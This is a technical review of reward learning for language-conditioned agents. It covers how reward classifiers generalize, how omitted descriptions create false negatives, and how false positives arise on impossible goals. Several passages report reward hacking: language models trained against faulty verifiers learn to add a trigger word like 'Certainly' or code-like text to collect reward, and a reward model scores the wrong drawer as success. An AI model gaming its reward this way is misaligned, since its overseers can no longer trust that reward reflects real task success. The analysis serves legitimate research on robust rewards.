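The whole-scene reward function had an F1 of only 0.22 on new sentences, but this is not surprising because it had also failed to learn the described goals, scoring 0.60 on familiar sentences. The comparison shows that the object structure helps IMAGINE learn, but not how much of the generalization depends on it. The structure also does not guarantee generalization. When Karch and colleagues added more objects to the scene, the policy's success on withheld goals fell quickly, unlike its success on described goals.

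AGILE, which learned its reward from a prepared dataset, generalized with a different kind of built-in structure. Bahdanau and colleagues withheld a tenth of its 990 instructions, and the agent did as well on these as on the rest. Its network assembled a separate module for each word and connected these modules according to the instruction's grammar, so its designers had built in how words combine. Withholding a tenth of the instructions is also an easier test than withholding every sentence that pairs two particular words, because an agent that has never read "put a red circle above a blue square" may still have practised putting red circles above other things.

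Other evidence suggests that an agent can generalize without either kind of structure. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained an agent that combined images of a simulated 3D room with the instruction in a standard network. It learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time. In a similar test, objects it had only lifted before were put on a bed or a tray with over 90% accuracy. Hill and colleagues also tested new colour-shape pairs. In some trials the wrong object shared the target's colour or its shape, so the agent had to use both words, unlike an IMAGINE policy looking for the only tree in the scene.

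The agent's success depended heavily on its surroundings. In a version of the "put" task with only ten objects, the agent practised putting three of them on the bed and succeeded with the other seven 63% of the time in the 3D room. In a flat grid, it succeeded 40% of the time with a fixed viewpoint and 60% when the view moved with the agent. Playground is also a flat world seen from a fixed viewpoint, so generalizing there may be especially hard for a network without object structure. The comparison is loose because IMAGINE receives lists of properties instead of images.

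The variety of words matters too. Hill and colleagues trained agents on instructions such as "find a not box" in a room with a box and one other object. Agents that practised with six words were right 40% of the time on new words, which is worse than guessing. With 100 words they reached 78%. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) found a similar effect with sentences made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. An agent that practised a third of the combinations of six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns succeeded on 85.1% of the remaining goals. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, this fell to 29%. The smaller vocabulary also meant fewer sentences to practise, about 16 instead of 60, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more words from that of more practice goals.

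Both studies tested whether an agent could carry out new instructions, which is not the same as judging whether it has succeeded. Hill and colleagues' agent learned from the simulator's true reward. They also trained a classifier, with almost the same network, to pick out the object that matched an instruction from a single still image. The classifier was right 80% of the time on new colour-shape pairs, while the agent, which could move around and see the objects from many angles, was right every time. IMAGINE's reward function is also a classifier, trained only on the final state of each episode. It might generalize better if it were trained on more of each trajectory, but the partner would then have to describe more than the ending.

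Karch, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test of how much structure a reward function needs, in *Grounding Spatio-Temporal Language with Transformers*. They trained a classifier to judge whether a sentence was true of a whole episode in an extended Playground, whose language also covers the past and the positions of objects relative to one another. A program generated 56,837 episodes, with at least 50 examples for each of 2,672 descriptions, so the classifier could be trained on rare events without first training an agent skilled enough to produce them.

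Several of their networks were Transformers, which learn how strongly each part of the input should affect the others. The best ones kept a separate representation of each object but, unlike IMAGINE, did not judge each object independently. They solved the tests with new colour-object pairs, such as "red cat", and with "grow" applied to plants. (As in IMAGINE, withholding the plant words does not rule out sentences about a "thing" growing.) Networks that merged all the objects at each moment into a single list of numbers did much worse. This suggests that a reward function benefits from keeping objects separate but can learn how to use them.

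Other combinations were much harder. The training sentences included "right most" and "left of" but not "right of", and scores on "right of" dropped. Scores also dropped on "was left of" and "was grasp", which refer to the past. "Was grasp red cat" means the agent held the cat and then let go, but Transformers that processed each word separately scored close to zero on such sentences. Karch and colleagues suggest that these networks had tied "grasp" directly to the entry showing that an object is in the hand, and so ignored "was". Condensing the sentence into one list of numbers before comparing it with the scene raised F1 on "was grasp" by 0.45 to 0.71, but lowered it on "right of" by 0.14 to 0.20. Results on these three tests also varied widely between training runs, much as IMAGINE's scores on withheld goals had.

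The researchers also tested whether their networks took shortcuts, such as accepting "grasp red cat" merely because the episode involved a red cat or because the agent grasped something. They used false descriptions of episodes that contained either the right object or the right action. F1 fell by less than 5%, so the networks were not just recognising single words.

### Reward models for robots since 2025

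Many recent reward models for robots start from vision-language models already trained on large collections of images and text. Few everyday words are as new to them as "flower" was to IMAGINE. But *CriticHack* (2026) shows, with a reward model called Robometer, that a model may not use all the familiar words in a goal description when judging success.

The robot's task was to open a particular drawer with another also within reach. *CriticHack* used Robometer to rescore recordings of 3,584 attempts, changing only the instruction. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", the scores fell to almost nothing, so Robometer responded to the type of task. But when the instruction named the other drawer, attempts that had opened the originally requested drawer scored higher than before, although they should now have counted as failures.

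*CriticHack* then tried to correct for this by subtracting each attempt's score under the wrong instruction from its score under the right one. If the model could tell the drawers apart, successes should have a higher difference than attempts that opened the wrong drawer. In random pairs of one success and one wrong-drawer attempt, the success had the higher difference only about 19% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *CriticHack* concludes that the model needs training data showing the same action on a different object.

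Several other studies test generalization, but they test new combinations of words less directly. *RoboReward* compared 22 vision-language models and found large, uneven drops in accuracy across types of robot and scene. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) withheld button pressing, drawer opening and door opening. It calls the last two tasks compositional because the robot must reach the object and then manipulate it. A reward model could track progress through those stages without representing how the words in the instruction fit together.

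In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), a formal language specifies how the parts of a task combine, whereas IMAGINE had to learn this from examples. The agent learns the meanings of the language's terms and then trains on rewards it generates itself. One task is to visit a red object, then a blue one, then a green one, while avoiding triangles. Some tasks require behaviour that is rare or absent in the training data.

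*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses a language model to organise each observation into objects and their attributes, then bases the reward on how similar the result is to the goal. Without training on the test goals, this method produced rewards 60% closer to the correct ones than a trained critic's, on a standard measure of distance between reward functions. The improvement over simply asking a language model to judge was only 8%. Explicit object structure may matter less when the judging model has already learned a great deal about objects.

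The training data that *CriticHack* calls for resembles the negative examples that closed-world labelling produces, such as holding a blue lamp when the goal is "grasp red lamp". *ReWiND* (2025), a robot system, also trains its reward model on mismatches, by assigning zero progress to a video paired with the wrong instruction. The benefit depends on how similar the paired tasks are, since a mismatch between opening a drawer and picking up a cup would teach the model little about which drawer to open. IMAGINE gets many close mismatches without anyone selecting them, but it relies on an exhaustive partner to label them correctly.

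## Experiments with missing descriptions and the false negatives they cause

When the agent grasps a red lamp, an exhaustive partner says all five sentences that the grasp makes true. A person would probably mention only one, and under closed-world labelling the agent would then store the other four as failures. Language models that describe episodes also leave out goals the agent has achieved.

When the partner is absent for an episode, the agent gets no labels from it, so it has less data, but the data it has are correct. The agent discovers goals later and its reward function takes longer to train, but given enough episodes, it should end up with much the same reward function as an agent whose partner was always present. A partner who is present but omits descriptions adds wrong labels, and further episodes with that partner add more of them in the same proportion.

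The agent has to know whether the partner was watching. Suppose an exhaustive partner watches one episode in ten, and the agent takes the silence after the other nine to mean that it achieved nothing. It would then label nine tenths of its successes as failures, just as if the partner had watched every episode and left out 90% of the true sentences. A program can signal that it is absent, but it is harder for the agent to tell when a person is not watching, because the person may be in the room but looking at a phone.

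### How omissions lower the classifier's output

Let y be 1 if the agent has achieved a goal in state x, and 0 if it hasn't. Let s be 1 if the partner mentions the goal. The classifier trains on s, because the agent never observes y. Assume that the partner says nothing false and mentions each achieved goal with the same probability c, whatever the details of the state. A goal gets the label 1 only if the agent achieved it and the partner mentioned it, so

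P(s = 1 | x) = c × P(y = 1 | x)

A well-calibrated classifier's outputs match the actual frequencies of the labels, so its output for a state is c times the true probability of success.

Suppose the partner says one of the five red-lamp sentences, picked at random, so that c = 0.2. Over 100 episodes that end with a red lamp in the hand, "grasp red lamp" is labeled 1 about 20 times and 0 about 80 times. The states don't differ in any way that predicts the label, so the classifier's best output is 0.2 for all of them. With a threshold of 0.5, the reward is always 0, so recall for this goal is also 0. Training on more episodes doesn't fix this, because it only brings the output closer to 0.2.

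The same happens whenever c is below 0.5, because the output can't exceed c. If c is between 0.5 and 1, clear successes still earn a reward but doubtful ones may not. At c = 0.6, for example, the true probability of success has to be above 0.83 to earn a reward.

IMAGINE's running F1 score would also be misleading, because the partner's descriptions serve as its ground truth. Four fifths of a perfect classifier's positive outputs would count as mistakes, so its precision would be 0.2. Even with a recall of 1, its F1 would be only 0.33.

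This derivation assumes that the classifier trains on labels in the proportions in which they arrive. IMAGINE's balanced batches, with 20% positives for each goal, give it considerable protection. Let r be the share of a goal's zeros that are really successes. For a state that clearly achieves the goal, the output becomes

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8r)

The output is above 0.5 as long as r, the fraction of zero labels that are wrong, is below one quarter. For example, if the agent ends 2% of its episodes holding a red lamp and the partner mentions a fifth of those successes, about 1.6% of the zero labels are wrong and the output is 0.94.

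"Grasp any red thing" is more vulnerable to omissions. An agent that ends nearly every episode holding something might be holding something red a third of the time. With the same partner, 29% of the zeros for this goal would be wrong and the output would be 0.47, just below the threshold. Omissions would affect broad, frequently achieved goals first, and the agent could stop earning rewards for a goal because it had become good at achieving it.

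Balancing the batches does not replace the missing examples. At c = 0.2 the agent has a fifth of the positive examples an exhaustive partner would have supplied, so each one has to appear five times as often. A neural network trained repeatedly on the same few lamps may memorise them instead of learning what they have in common.

### Estimating how much the partner leaves out

Positive-unlabelled learning is learning from some confirmed positives and many examples that could be positive or negative. The equation above comes from *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008). Elkan and Noto were working on biological databases. Such a database might list proteins that help send signals across cell membranes, but nobody keeps a list of the proteins that don't.

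Since the output is the true probability multiplied by a constant c, the classifier still ranks states in the right order. Only the threshold needs to change, from 0.5 to 0.5c, which is 0.1 in the lamp example. To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's output over labelled positives held out of training. These are all real successes, so the average should be close to c.

One experiment tested the correction on 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, with labels on only 20% of the positives. Twenty held-out labelled points gave an estimate of 0.193 for c, the probability that a positive point is labelled. The corrected classifier agreed closely with one trained on complete labels wherever positive and negative points were both common.

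Their second method keeps the threshold at 0.5 and retrains the classifier, counting each unlabelled example as partly positive. If g is the first classifier's output, the positive part has the weight

w = (1 − c)/c × g/(1 − g)

For an unmentioned grasp of a red lamp, g and c are both 0.2, so w = 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the example counts entirely as a success. For an empty hand, g is close to 0 and so is w.

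An agent could apply either method without asking its partner anything. It would need a separate c for each goal, because a partner may say "red lamp" far more often than "furniture". If it balances its batches, it would also have to account for that, because balancing changes what the outputs mean.

Both methods assume that, for any one goal, omissions are random. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) reports that this often fails because most such data is subject to selection. For example, the more obvious positives may be the ones that get labelled. Suppose the agent grasps large and small red lamps equally often, and the partner mentions 90% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones. The classifier then outputs 0.9 for large lamps and 0.1 for small ones. Nine tenths of the labelled examples involve large lamps, so the estimate of c is 0.82 and the corrected threshold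 is 0.41. The agent still gets no reward for grasping a small lamp, so in effect it has learned that "lamp" means a large lamp.

Methods that allow for biased omissions usually have to estimate how likely each positive example was to be labeled, or make restrictive assumptions about how the labels arise. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* proposes a more general assumption. Researchers working with human partners would still have to check whether any such assumption describes how people choose what to mention.

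### IMAGINE with less feedback

Colas and colleagues tested IMAGINE with four kinds of reduced feedback, using five training runs for each. They measured success on the 64 goals withheld from the partner and compared these agents, which could all imagine goals, with an agent that received full feedback but couldn't imagine goals.

| Feedback | Success on withheld goals, compared with full feedback and no imagination |
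|---|---|
| Exhaustive partner, with a 10% chance of being present in each episode | About the same |
| The same amount of feedback, all in the first 10% of episodes | Significantly higher |
| One positive and one negative description after every episode | About the same |
| One positive and one negative description after half of the episodes | About the same |

The comparison changes both the amount of feedback and the use of imagination. With full feedback, imagination raised success from 51% to 76%, so "about the same" means that reducing the feedback lowered success by roughly as much as imagination raised it. The comparison is also rough because it rests on five runs. If results varied between runs as much as in the main experiments, two averages would have to differ by about 15 percentage points for the difference to be significant.

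Feedback given only in the first 10% of training worked better than the same amount spread over all of it. Colas and colleagues compare this to the way children need less attention as they grow up. With early feedback, the agent discovers its goals sooner, and its policy can train for the remaining 90% with a reward function that has already learned a good deal. The result is still somewhat surprising, because an unskilled agent achieves fewer things for the partner to describe.

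The last two conditions used very few labels. Once the agent knows all 192 of the partner's goals, an exhaustive partner provides 192 labels per episode, compared with two in the third condition and an average of one in the fourth. The difference in positive labels is much smaller. If a typical episode makes five descriptions true, an exhaustive partner who is present 10% of the time provides an average of half a positive label per episode, the same as in the fourth condition. That may be why these agents performed similarly.

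These two conditions don't test what happens when a partner leaves out true descriptions. The partner names a goal the agent did not achieve, so the agent has a true negative example and no longer needs to treat unmentioned goals as failures. A direct test would have the partner mention only one in five true sentences while the agent continued with closed-world labelling. Running this test at several values of c, with and without balanced batches, would show whether the reward function fails where the equations predict.

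### Discarding likely successes

Bahdanau and colleagues encountered a similar problem with AGILE, which uses the agent's own states as negative examples. As the agent improves, more of these states actually achieve the goal. This worsens both the reward function and the policy that depends on it.

AGILE ranks the agent's states by the reward function's output, discards the highest-scoring ones as possible successes, and uses only the rest as negative examples. Discarding 75% of the states gave the best results. Such a high percentage is reasonable because AGILE stores states from throughout the episode. An agent that reaches its goal after eight of an episode's 30 steps and stays there spends 73% of its time in states that satisfy the instruction.

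With 75% discarded, training remained stable, the reward function's accuracy peaked at 99.5%, and false negatives stayed below 3%. When Bahdanau and colleagues discarded less, the agent learned faster at first but began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. In preliminary experiments with no discarding, the reward function did not learn properly.

Discarding too many zeros creates false positives, because the highest-scoring states also include the most informative failures. Suppose the hand holds a red lamp in ten of 100 final states, and the partner mentions two of those ten. The agent labels the other 98 states zero for "grasp red lamp", and eight of those labels are wrong. If it discards the ten highest-scoring zeros, it might remove all eight, along with two near misses in which the hand touches the lamp without gripping it. If it discards 30, it loses at least 22 real failures,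 and it may then have no examples left from which to learn that touching a lamp is different from grasping it.

The method can also preserve the reward function's mistakes. If the function wrongly gives touching a high score, the method discards the examples that would have corrected it. An autotelic agent would also have difficulty choosing how much to discard for each goal, since it may grasp something red in a third of its episodes and a red lamp in only 2%.

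Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how well an agent would learn if every false negative were discarded. Their agent learned to follow instructions in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, from an expert's demonstrations. Its reward came from a classifier trained to tell the expert's trajectories from the agent's. The researchers used the simulator's true reward to remove all the agent's successes from the classifier's negative examples, but did not show that reward to the agent. The table gives the agent's success rates.

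| Task | Fewest demonstrations: successes left in | Fewest demonstrations: successes removed | Most demonstrations: successes left in | Most demonstrations: successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Pick up an object in a given location | 60.4% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.9% | 66.7% | 94.9% | 97.4% |

The mislabelled successes did far more damage when demonstrations were scarce. For the first task, the sets ranged from about 2,000 demonstrations to 125,000. This effect of scarcity is a problem for an agent whose partner says little, because each omission removes a positive example and adds a false negative. The comparison is indirect, though, because Żołna and colleagues' agent started with the expert's successes and had no partner.

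They also found a remedy that doesn't need the true reward. They paired each of the agent's trajectories with a different, randomly chosen instruction and used these mismatched pairs as negative examples. Together with a second classifier that learned to recognise unfinished demonstrations, this raised success on all three tasks to between 96.5% and 98.9% with the fewest demonstrations.

The method assumes that a trajectory rarely satisfies two instructions. In the red-lamp example, the agent knows twelve goals and its grasp achieves five of them. If the partner mentions one, four of the other eleven are also true, so a negative example chosen at random from those eleven would be wrong 36% of the time. Closed-world labelling already treats all eleven as negatives for that state, and mislabels the same four.

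### Treating silence as missing information

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) train on all of the agent's experience without assuming that it is all failure. They first calculate the classifier's average loss as if every one of the agent's states were a failure, which penalises the classifier for recognising the successes among them. To cancel this penalty, they calculate the average loss on known successes, also treated as failures, multiply it by η, the assumed share of successes in the agent's experience, and subtract it. They also stop the result from falling much below zero, because a large neural network could otherwise push it down by memorising examples.

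On a task where a simulated robot arm lifted an object, this method nearly matched the expert and did better than treating all of the agent's experience as failure. Xu and Denil also tested the ordinary classifier on expert demonstrations that it hadn't trained on. As the agent improved, the classifier began to memorise its training demonstrations, so it still accepted those but accepted fewer and fewer of the new ones.

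The classifier rejected everything when η was too low and accepted everything when η was too high. A value of 0.5 worked best for lifting. The correct value should rise as the agent improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed. IMAGINE would need a separate, changing value for each of its 192 described goals. If omissions were random, it could estimate each value by dividing the share of episodes in which the partner mentioned the goal by c.

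Research on incomplete labels continues. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) applies positive-unlabelled learning to agents with many goals, and states that treating all unlabelled examples as negative introduces a systematic bias. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) covers reward models for language models. Neither paper involves a partner who describes what an agent has done.

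The agent could also leave every unmentioned goal unlabelled, but the classifier would then have no negative examples. If the agent left only doubtful cases unlabelled, it would in effect be using AGILE's method. Another option is to abstain when giving rewards. In a separate experiment, Xu and Denil trained a second classifier to recognise states where the reward function was unreliable, and set the reward there to zero. This prevented false positives, such as a high reward when the arm had dropped the object out of the camera's view. But if the agent has succeeded, a reward of zero is another false negative. It would be safer to leave that step out of the policy's training.

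Explicit negatives spare the agent from guessing which goals it failed to achieve, and IMAGINE did reasonably well with one per episode. Their value depends on which failures the partner mentions. After the agent grasps a red lamp, most of the 187 goals it hasn't achieved, such as "grow green cow", are obvious failures. Hearing that it hasn't grown a cow teaches it little about lamps. But if it has only touched a lamp, hearing "you touched the lamp but didn't grasp it" corrects a likely mistake.

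The agent could get more useful feedback by asking for it. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) analyses a partner who never says no. When the learner asks about a positive example, the partner confirms it with a fixed probability ω. Otherwise, the partner gives no information. The learner keeps a set of candidate classifiers and asks only about examples on which they disagree. To make up for the lack of negative answers, it also rules out candidates that would accept too large a share of all examples.

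Mansouri and colleagues prove an upper limit, proportional to 1/ω, on the number of questions needed. A partner who confirms one success in five may therefore need five times as many questions as one who confirms them all. The proof assumes that the partner makes no mistakes and stays silent at random, and that one of the candidate classifiers is exactly right.

A partner who also answers no to the agent's questions would give it a true label every time. The agent should probably ask about the high-scoring states that AGILE discards, because these contain both unmentioned successes and near misses. After the red-lamp episode, it might ask whether it had grasped any furniture. A yes would remove a wrong zero from its memory, and a no would give it a difficult negative example. But each question settles only one label and takes some of the partner's time.

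## Tests with impossible or meaningless goals and the false positives they expose

Nothing in Playground makes a lamp grow, but IMAGINE can compose the goal "grow red lamp" and try to achieve it. The correct reward for this goal is always 0, so every reward of 1 is a false positive. As with any imagined goal, the partner provides no label that would directly correct the error.

When the agent pursues a known goal, the reward function's false positives lead to data that correct them. Suppose the function accepts "grasp red lamp" whenever the hand touches a red lamp. The policy learns to touch red lamps, so more episodes end that way, and the partner describes those endings without mentioning a grasp. Each of these episodes adds a label of 0 for a state that the function had wrongly accepted. Now suppose the function accepts "grow red lamp" whenever the hand carries water to a red lamp. The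 policy learns to do that too, but the resulting episodes add no labels for this sentence because it is not a known goal.

Training can still correct some errors indirectly. When nothing grows, an exhaustive partner doesn't say "you grow any red thing", so that known goal gets a 0 in the same state. The same classifier scores both sentences, and both contain "grow", so training on the known goal may change its output for the other, but may also leave the error in place.

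Hindsight relabelling can worsen the effect of false positives. IMAGINE uses its reward function to check candidate goals, which can include imagined ones. If the function accepted a meaningless goal in most states, that goal would appear repeatedly in the policy's training data.

False positives usually cause more concern than false negatives because they reinforce a wrong behaviour, while false negatives slow down learning of the right one, though this difference depends on several conditions.

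### The 136 imagined sentences

Once IMAGINE knows all 192 of the partner's goals, its word-swapping rule produces 136 new sentences. Colas and colleagues list them all, and they fall into four groups:

| Kind of goal | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable, and among the 64 withheld goals | grow any cactus, grasp red tree | 56 |
| Growing furniture or supplies | grow red lamp, grow any water | 56 |
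| Unfamiliar pairs of zones | go center top, go right top | 12 |
| Malformed | go left right, grasp red blue thing | 12 |

The eight withheld goals missing from the first row are the ones containing "flower", a word the agent never hears. The agent produces the malformed sentences by applying the rule too widely. "Grasp red cat" and "grasp any cat" differ by one word, so the agent treats "red" and "any" as interchangeable and turns "grasp any blue thing" into "grasp red blue thing".

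Therefore, 56 of the 136 goals, or 41%, are achievable. Colas and colleagues report 45% and don't explain the difference. Some of their classifications are debatable, since most people would take "go right top" to mean the top right corner. Counting the four goals of this kind as achievable would raise the share to 44%.

### Changing the mix of imagined goals

Colas and colleagues compared the word-swapping rule with four alternatives to see how much the useless goals matter. Each alternative added goals at the same pace as the original rule.

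| What the agent imagines | Success on withheld goals, compared with no imagination |
|---|---|
| The word-swapping rule's 136 goals | Higher |
| A random half of those goals | Higher |
| The 56 achievable goals and twice as many others, the additional ones being random words | No significant difference |
| Only random words | No significant difference |
| Only achievable goals, including the "flower" goals | Higher, about the same as with the word-swapping rule |

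The first and last rows show, surprisingly, that the word-swapping rule did as well as a perfect generator, even though more than half of the rule's goals are useless. Colas and colleagues conclude that the ratio of meaningful goals determines how well the agent generalizes, but this result doesn't fit such a simple relationship.

Lost practice time doesn't explain the pattern well either. The agent spends half its episodes on imagined goals. If it chooses evenly among them, it spends 50% of all episodes on achievable imagined goals with the perfect generator, about 21% with the word-swapping rule, and about 13% when the number of useless goals doubles. The drop from 50% to 21% did no visible harm, so the smaller drop to 13% is unlikely to have removed the whole benefit.

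The random sentences may themselves have harmed training. The reward function has to return a value even for "red grow left", and if it sometimes returned 1, the policy would have trained on arbitrary rewards. Colas and colleagues don't report those rewards, so this is a guess. There may also still have been a smaller benefit that ten training runs were too few to detect.

They measured exploration separately, by counting how many times in 600 episodes the agent ended up in one of a list of interactions, whether or not it had been aiming for it. The effects depended on the list:

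- On interactions from the partner's own descriptions, agents with the extra random goals, or only random goals, explored less than agents without imagination. They had less time left for goals that meant something.
- On interactions from the withheld goals, the perfect generator led to the most exploration. Imagining a random half of the goals led to more than imagining all of them, perhaps because the agent practised each one more and so mastered it better.
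- The third list consisted of bringing water or food to furniture or to another supply. Here the perfect generator brought no increase, because it never proposed such goals.

A perfect generator thus improves exploration only where its designers already know what is possible. If they had been wrong about lamps, an agent with the cruder rule would have been more likely to discover the mistake.

### Bringing water to the furniture

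Colas and colleagues compare an agent that tries to grow furniture to a child trying to feed a doll, and treat the behaviour as a sign of exploration. This seems fair at first, because an agent that has seen cats grow can't know that lamps don't until it tries. A failed attempt also gives it practice at carrying water, which hindsight relabelling can reuse for other goals.

Repeated attempts at an impossible goal are harder to justify than the first. IMAGINE cannot remove a goal from its list, so goals about growing furniture and supplies would take up about a fifth of its episodes for the rest of training. The social partner even helps with these attempts by adding a supply to the scene whenever the goal begins with "grow", whereas a parent would probably tell a child that a lamp can't grow.

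A reward error could produce the same behaviour, and the interaction counts can't distinguish such an error from exploration. A policy trained on animals may carry water to a lamp even if it is never rewarded for doing so. If every attempt earns a reward of 0, no other action looks better, so the habit might persist.

The reward function may get these goals right. After training, its attention vector for "grow" goals selected the change in an object's size, and furniture never changes size. But the published vectors come from a single training run.

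Colas and colleagues did not directly measure false positives on impossible goals. They report F1 and the policy's success on the described and withheld goals, all of which are achievable. None of these scores would change if the reward function accepted "grow red lamp" in every state.

F1 wouldn't work for impossible goals. There are no real successes to detect, so recall is undefined, and precision is zero if the reward function accepts any attempt. A better measure is the false-positive rate, the share of failures that the function accepts. Nobody would need to label the data, because every attempt to grow a lamp is a failure. The researchers could run the function on their 50,000 recorded trajectories with each of the 56 goals about growing furniture and supplies, and count how often it outputs 1. They should then repeat the count on trajectories from a policy that has practised those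 goals, since practice may have led to false positives that don't appear in the recordings.

### Adding errors to a correct reward

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, compared the two kinds of error by deliberately adding them to a correct reward. They had noticed that agents often learned badly from vision-language models. They had a model score how well an agent's trajectory matched an instruction in one of three games. Agents trained this way did 41% to 49% worse on average than an agent rewarded only for exploring new situations. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they received rewards for falling off cliffs.

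The models also gave high scores when the trajectory clearly did not fulfill the instruction. Huang and colleagues created these cases from matching pairs by negating the instruction, swapping the order of its two parts, or cutting the trajectory off after the first part. These tests resemble the one missing for IMAGINE, because the researchers knew in advance that the correct answer was no.

They then made two faulty versions of a correct reward. One left out a percentage of the subgoal rewards. The other kept all of them but also gave a small reward of 0.1 the first time the agent reached certain other places, which covered the same percentage of the map. These false positives did more harm than the missing rewards. However, 20% of the map may contain far more places than 20% of the subgoals, so equal percentages don't mean equal amounts of error.

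Huang and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, in which they treat the reward as an estimate of how much the agent can still earn from its current state. An earlier result limits the damage that a bad estimate can do, provided the estimate is never too high. A single false positive can break that condition and remove the guarantee, but the argument doesn't show that learning gets slower as a result.

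They acknowledge that their tasks offered very few correct rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false ones. They also acknowledge that rewarding partial success can sometimes help an agent explore. AGILE's early false positives seem to have helped it explore.

#### Random errors

Many recent experiments train language models on problems where a program, called a verifier, checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed verifiers that make errors at random. The outcome depends on

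J = recall − false-positive rate

If p is the probability of a wrong answer, their model gives its rate of change as

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, p falls towards 0, however noisy the verifier. When J is 0 learning stalls, and when J is negative the model gets worse.

The two errors count equally in J. A verifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3 has the same J, 0.6, as one with a recall of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. Late in training, false negatives do more harm than false positives, because almost every answer is correct by then and few wrong ones are left to accept. With no false negatives, p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², but with some it falls only in proportion to 1/t.

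*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested 25 combinations of error rates on programming problems. With 50% false positives and 5% false negatives, the best average score was 0.878. With the rates swapped, it was 0.896. The difference is small and comes from a single random seed, and swapping the rates can also change the verifier's overall accuracy, so the result doesn't show which error is worse in general.

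Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, kept the total amount of reward error fixed and varied how much of it was excess reward and how much was missing reward. Their language model learned arithmetic less well when more of the error was excess reward. They explain that missing rewards weaken the push towards correct answers, while excess rewards also push the model towards wrong ones.

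#### Errors a policy can learn to cause

Between updates, IMAGINE's reward function gives the same output every time it receives the same state and goal, so its errors are repeatable, and a policy that reaches a wrongly rewarded state can return to it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors by giving a verifier for arithmetic problems simple, predictable faults. In one condition, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and then mostly did the sum properly, but it stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. Its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier, according to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026).

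Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how answers with the trigger would have scored under a correct verifier, relative to other answers to the same question. If they would have scored better than average, as with "Certainly", the model keeps some of its skill. If they would have scored worse and the trigger is common from the start, performance collapses. A rare trigger that appears in bad answers tends to disappear, because correct answers earn rewards more reliably.

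A verifier's initial error rate did not reliably predict the outcome. One verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and learning levelled off. Another accepted errors in only one direction, so it made fewer mistakes at first, but the results were worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this second verifier pushed the model consistently in one direction.

False negatives were mostly milder than false positives, even in an extreme case. When the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept learning. But this requires another way to succeed. If the verifier rejected every correct answer to a category of problems, the model could learn nothing from that category.

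Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and similarly concluded that the harm depends less on how often an error occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. This helps explain results that otherwise seem to conflict. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error, with measurable losses when only 20% to 30% of the reference answers were wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that those wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes, not random errors. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy used a model from the Qwen family.

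None of these experiments involved an agent that sets itself impossible goals, but they suggest what might happen. An impossible goal has no correct behaviour to reward, so the first state that the reward function wrongly accepts becomes the only source of reward, even if that state is rare. The policy could learn to reach it because a classifier's errors, unlike random ones, are consistent.

The damage might still be small. Lamps can't grow, so an agent that learns a pointless routine for "grow red lamp" loses only practice time and perhaps some skill at related goals, because it uses the same policy network to grow red cats. False positives on achievable goals that the partner never mentions are probably worse. If the reward function counted "grow any cactus" as achieved whenever the agent brought food, the agent could keep bringing food and never learn to use water.

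### Filtering the goals

Colas and colleagues propose a filter that they did not test. The agent would train several reward functions and apply each one to the same set of trajectories. The functions should mostly agree on a meaningful goal, such as "grow any cactus", because they have all learned the words from related sentences, but each might return something different for a meaningless goal, such as "go left right". The agent would discard goals on which the functions disagree too much.

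Discarding goals on which reward functions disagree might catch malformed sentences, but "grow red lamp" has a clear meaning. Good reward functions would all return 0 for it in every state, so the filter would keep it. The agent could also discard goals that no trajectory has achieved, but early in training that would remove difficult goals along with impossible ones.

Counting agreements has a related problem. Two reward functions that each independently accept a random 2% of trajectories still agree about 96% of the time, because both usually return 0. The filter would have to measure agreement among the positive results, and for a rare goal there may be very few of these.

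It might also discard goals worth keeping. The accuracy of IMAGINE's reward function on the withheld goals varied widely between training runs, so separately trained reward functions would probably disagree about some of the achievable goals that imagination is supposed to add.

The most serious failure occurs when all the reward functions share an error. Suppose each of five functions wrongly accepts a state 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and no disagreement reveals the error. The functions in an ensemble for IMAGINE would all learn from one partner's descriptions, probably with the same network design. In the training examples, the hand is beside an animal whenever one grows, so every function might rely partly on the hand's position and accept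 a lamp that the agent has just watered. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of language models used as judges in which nine models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

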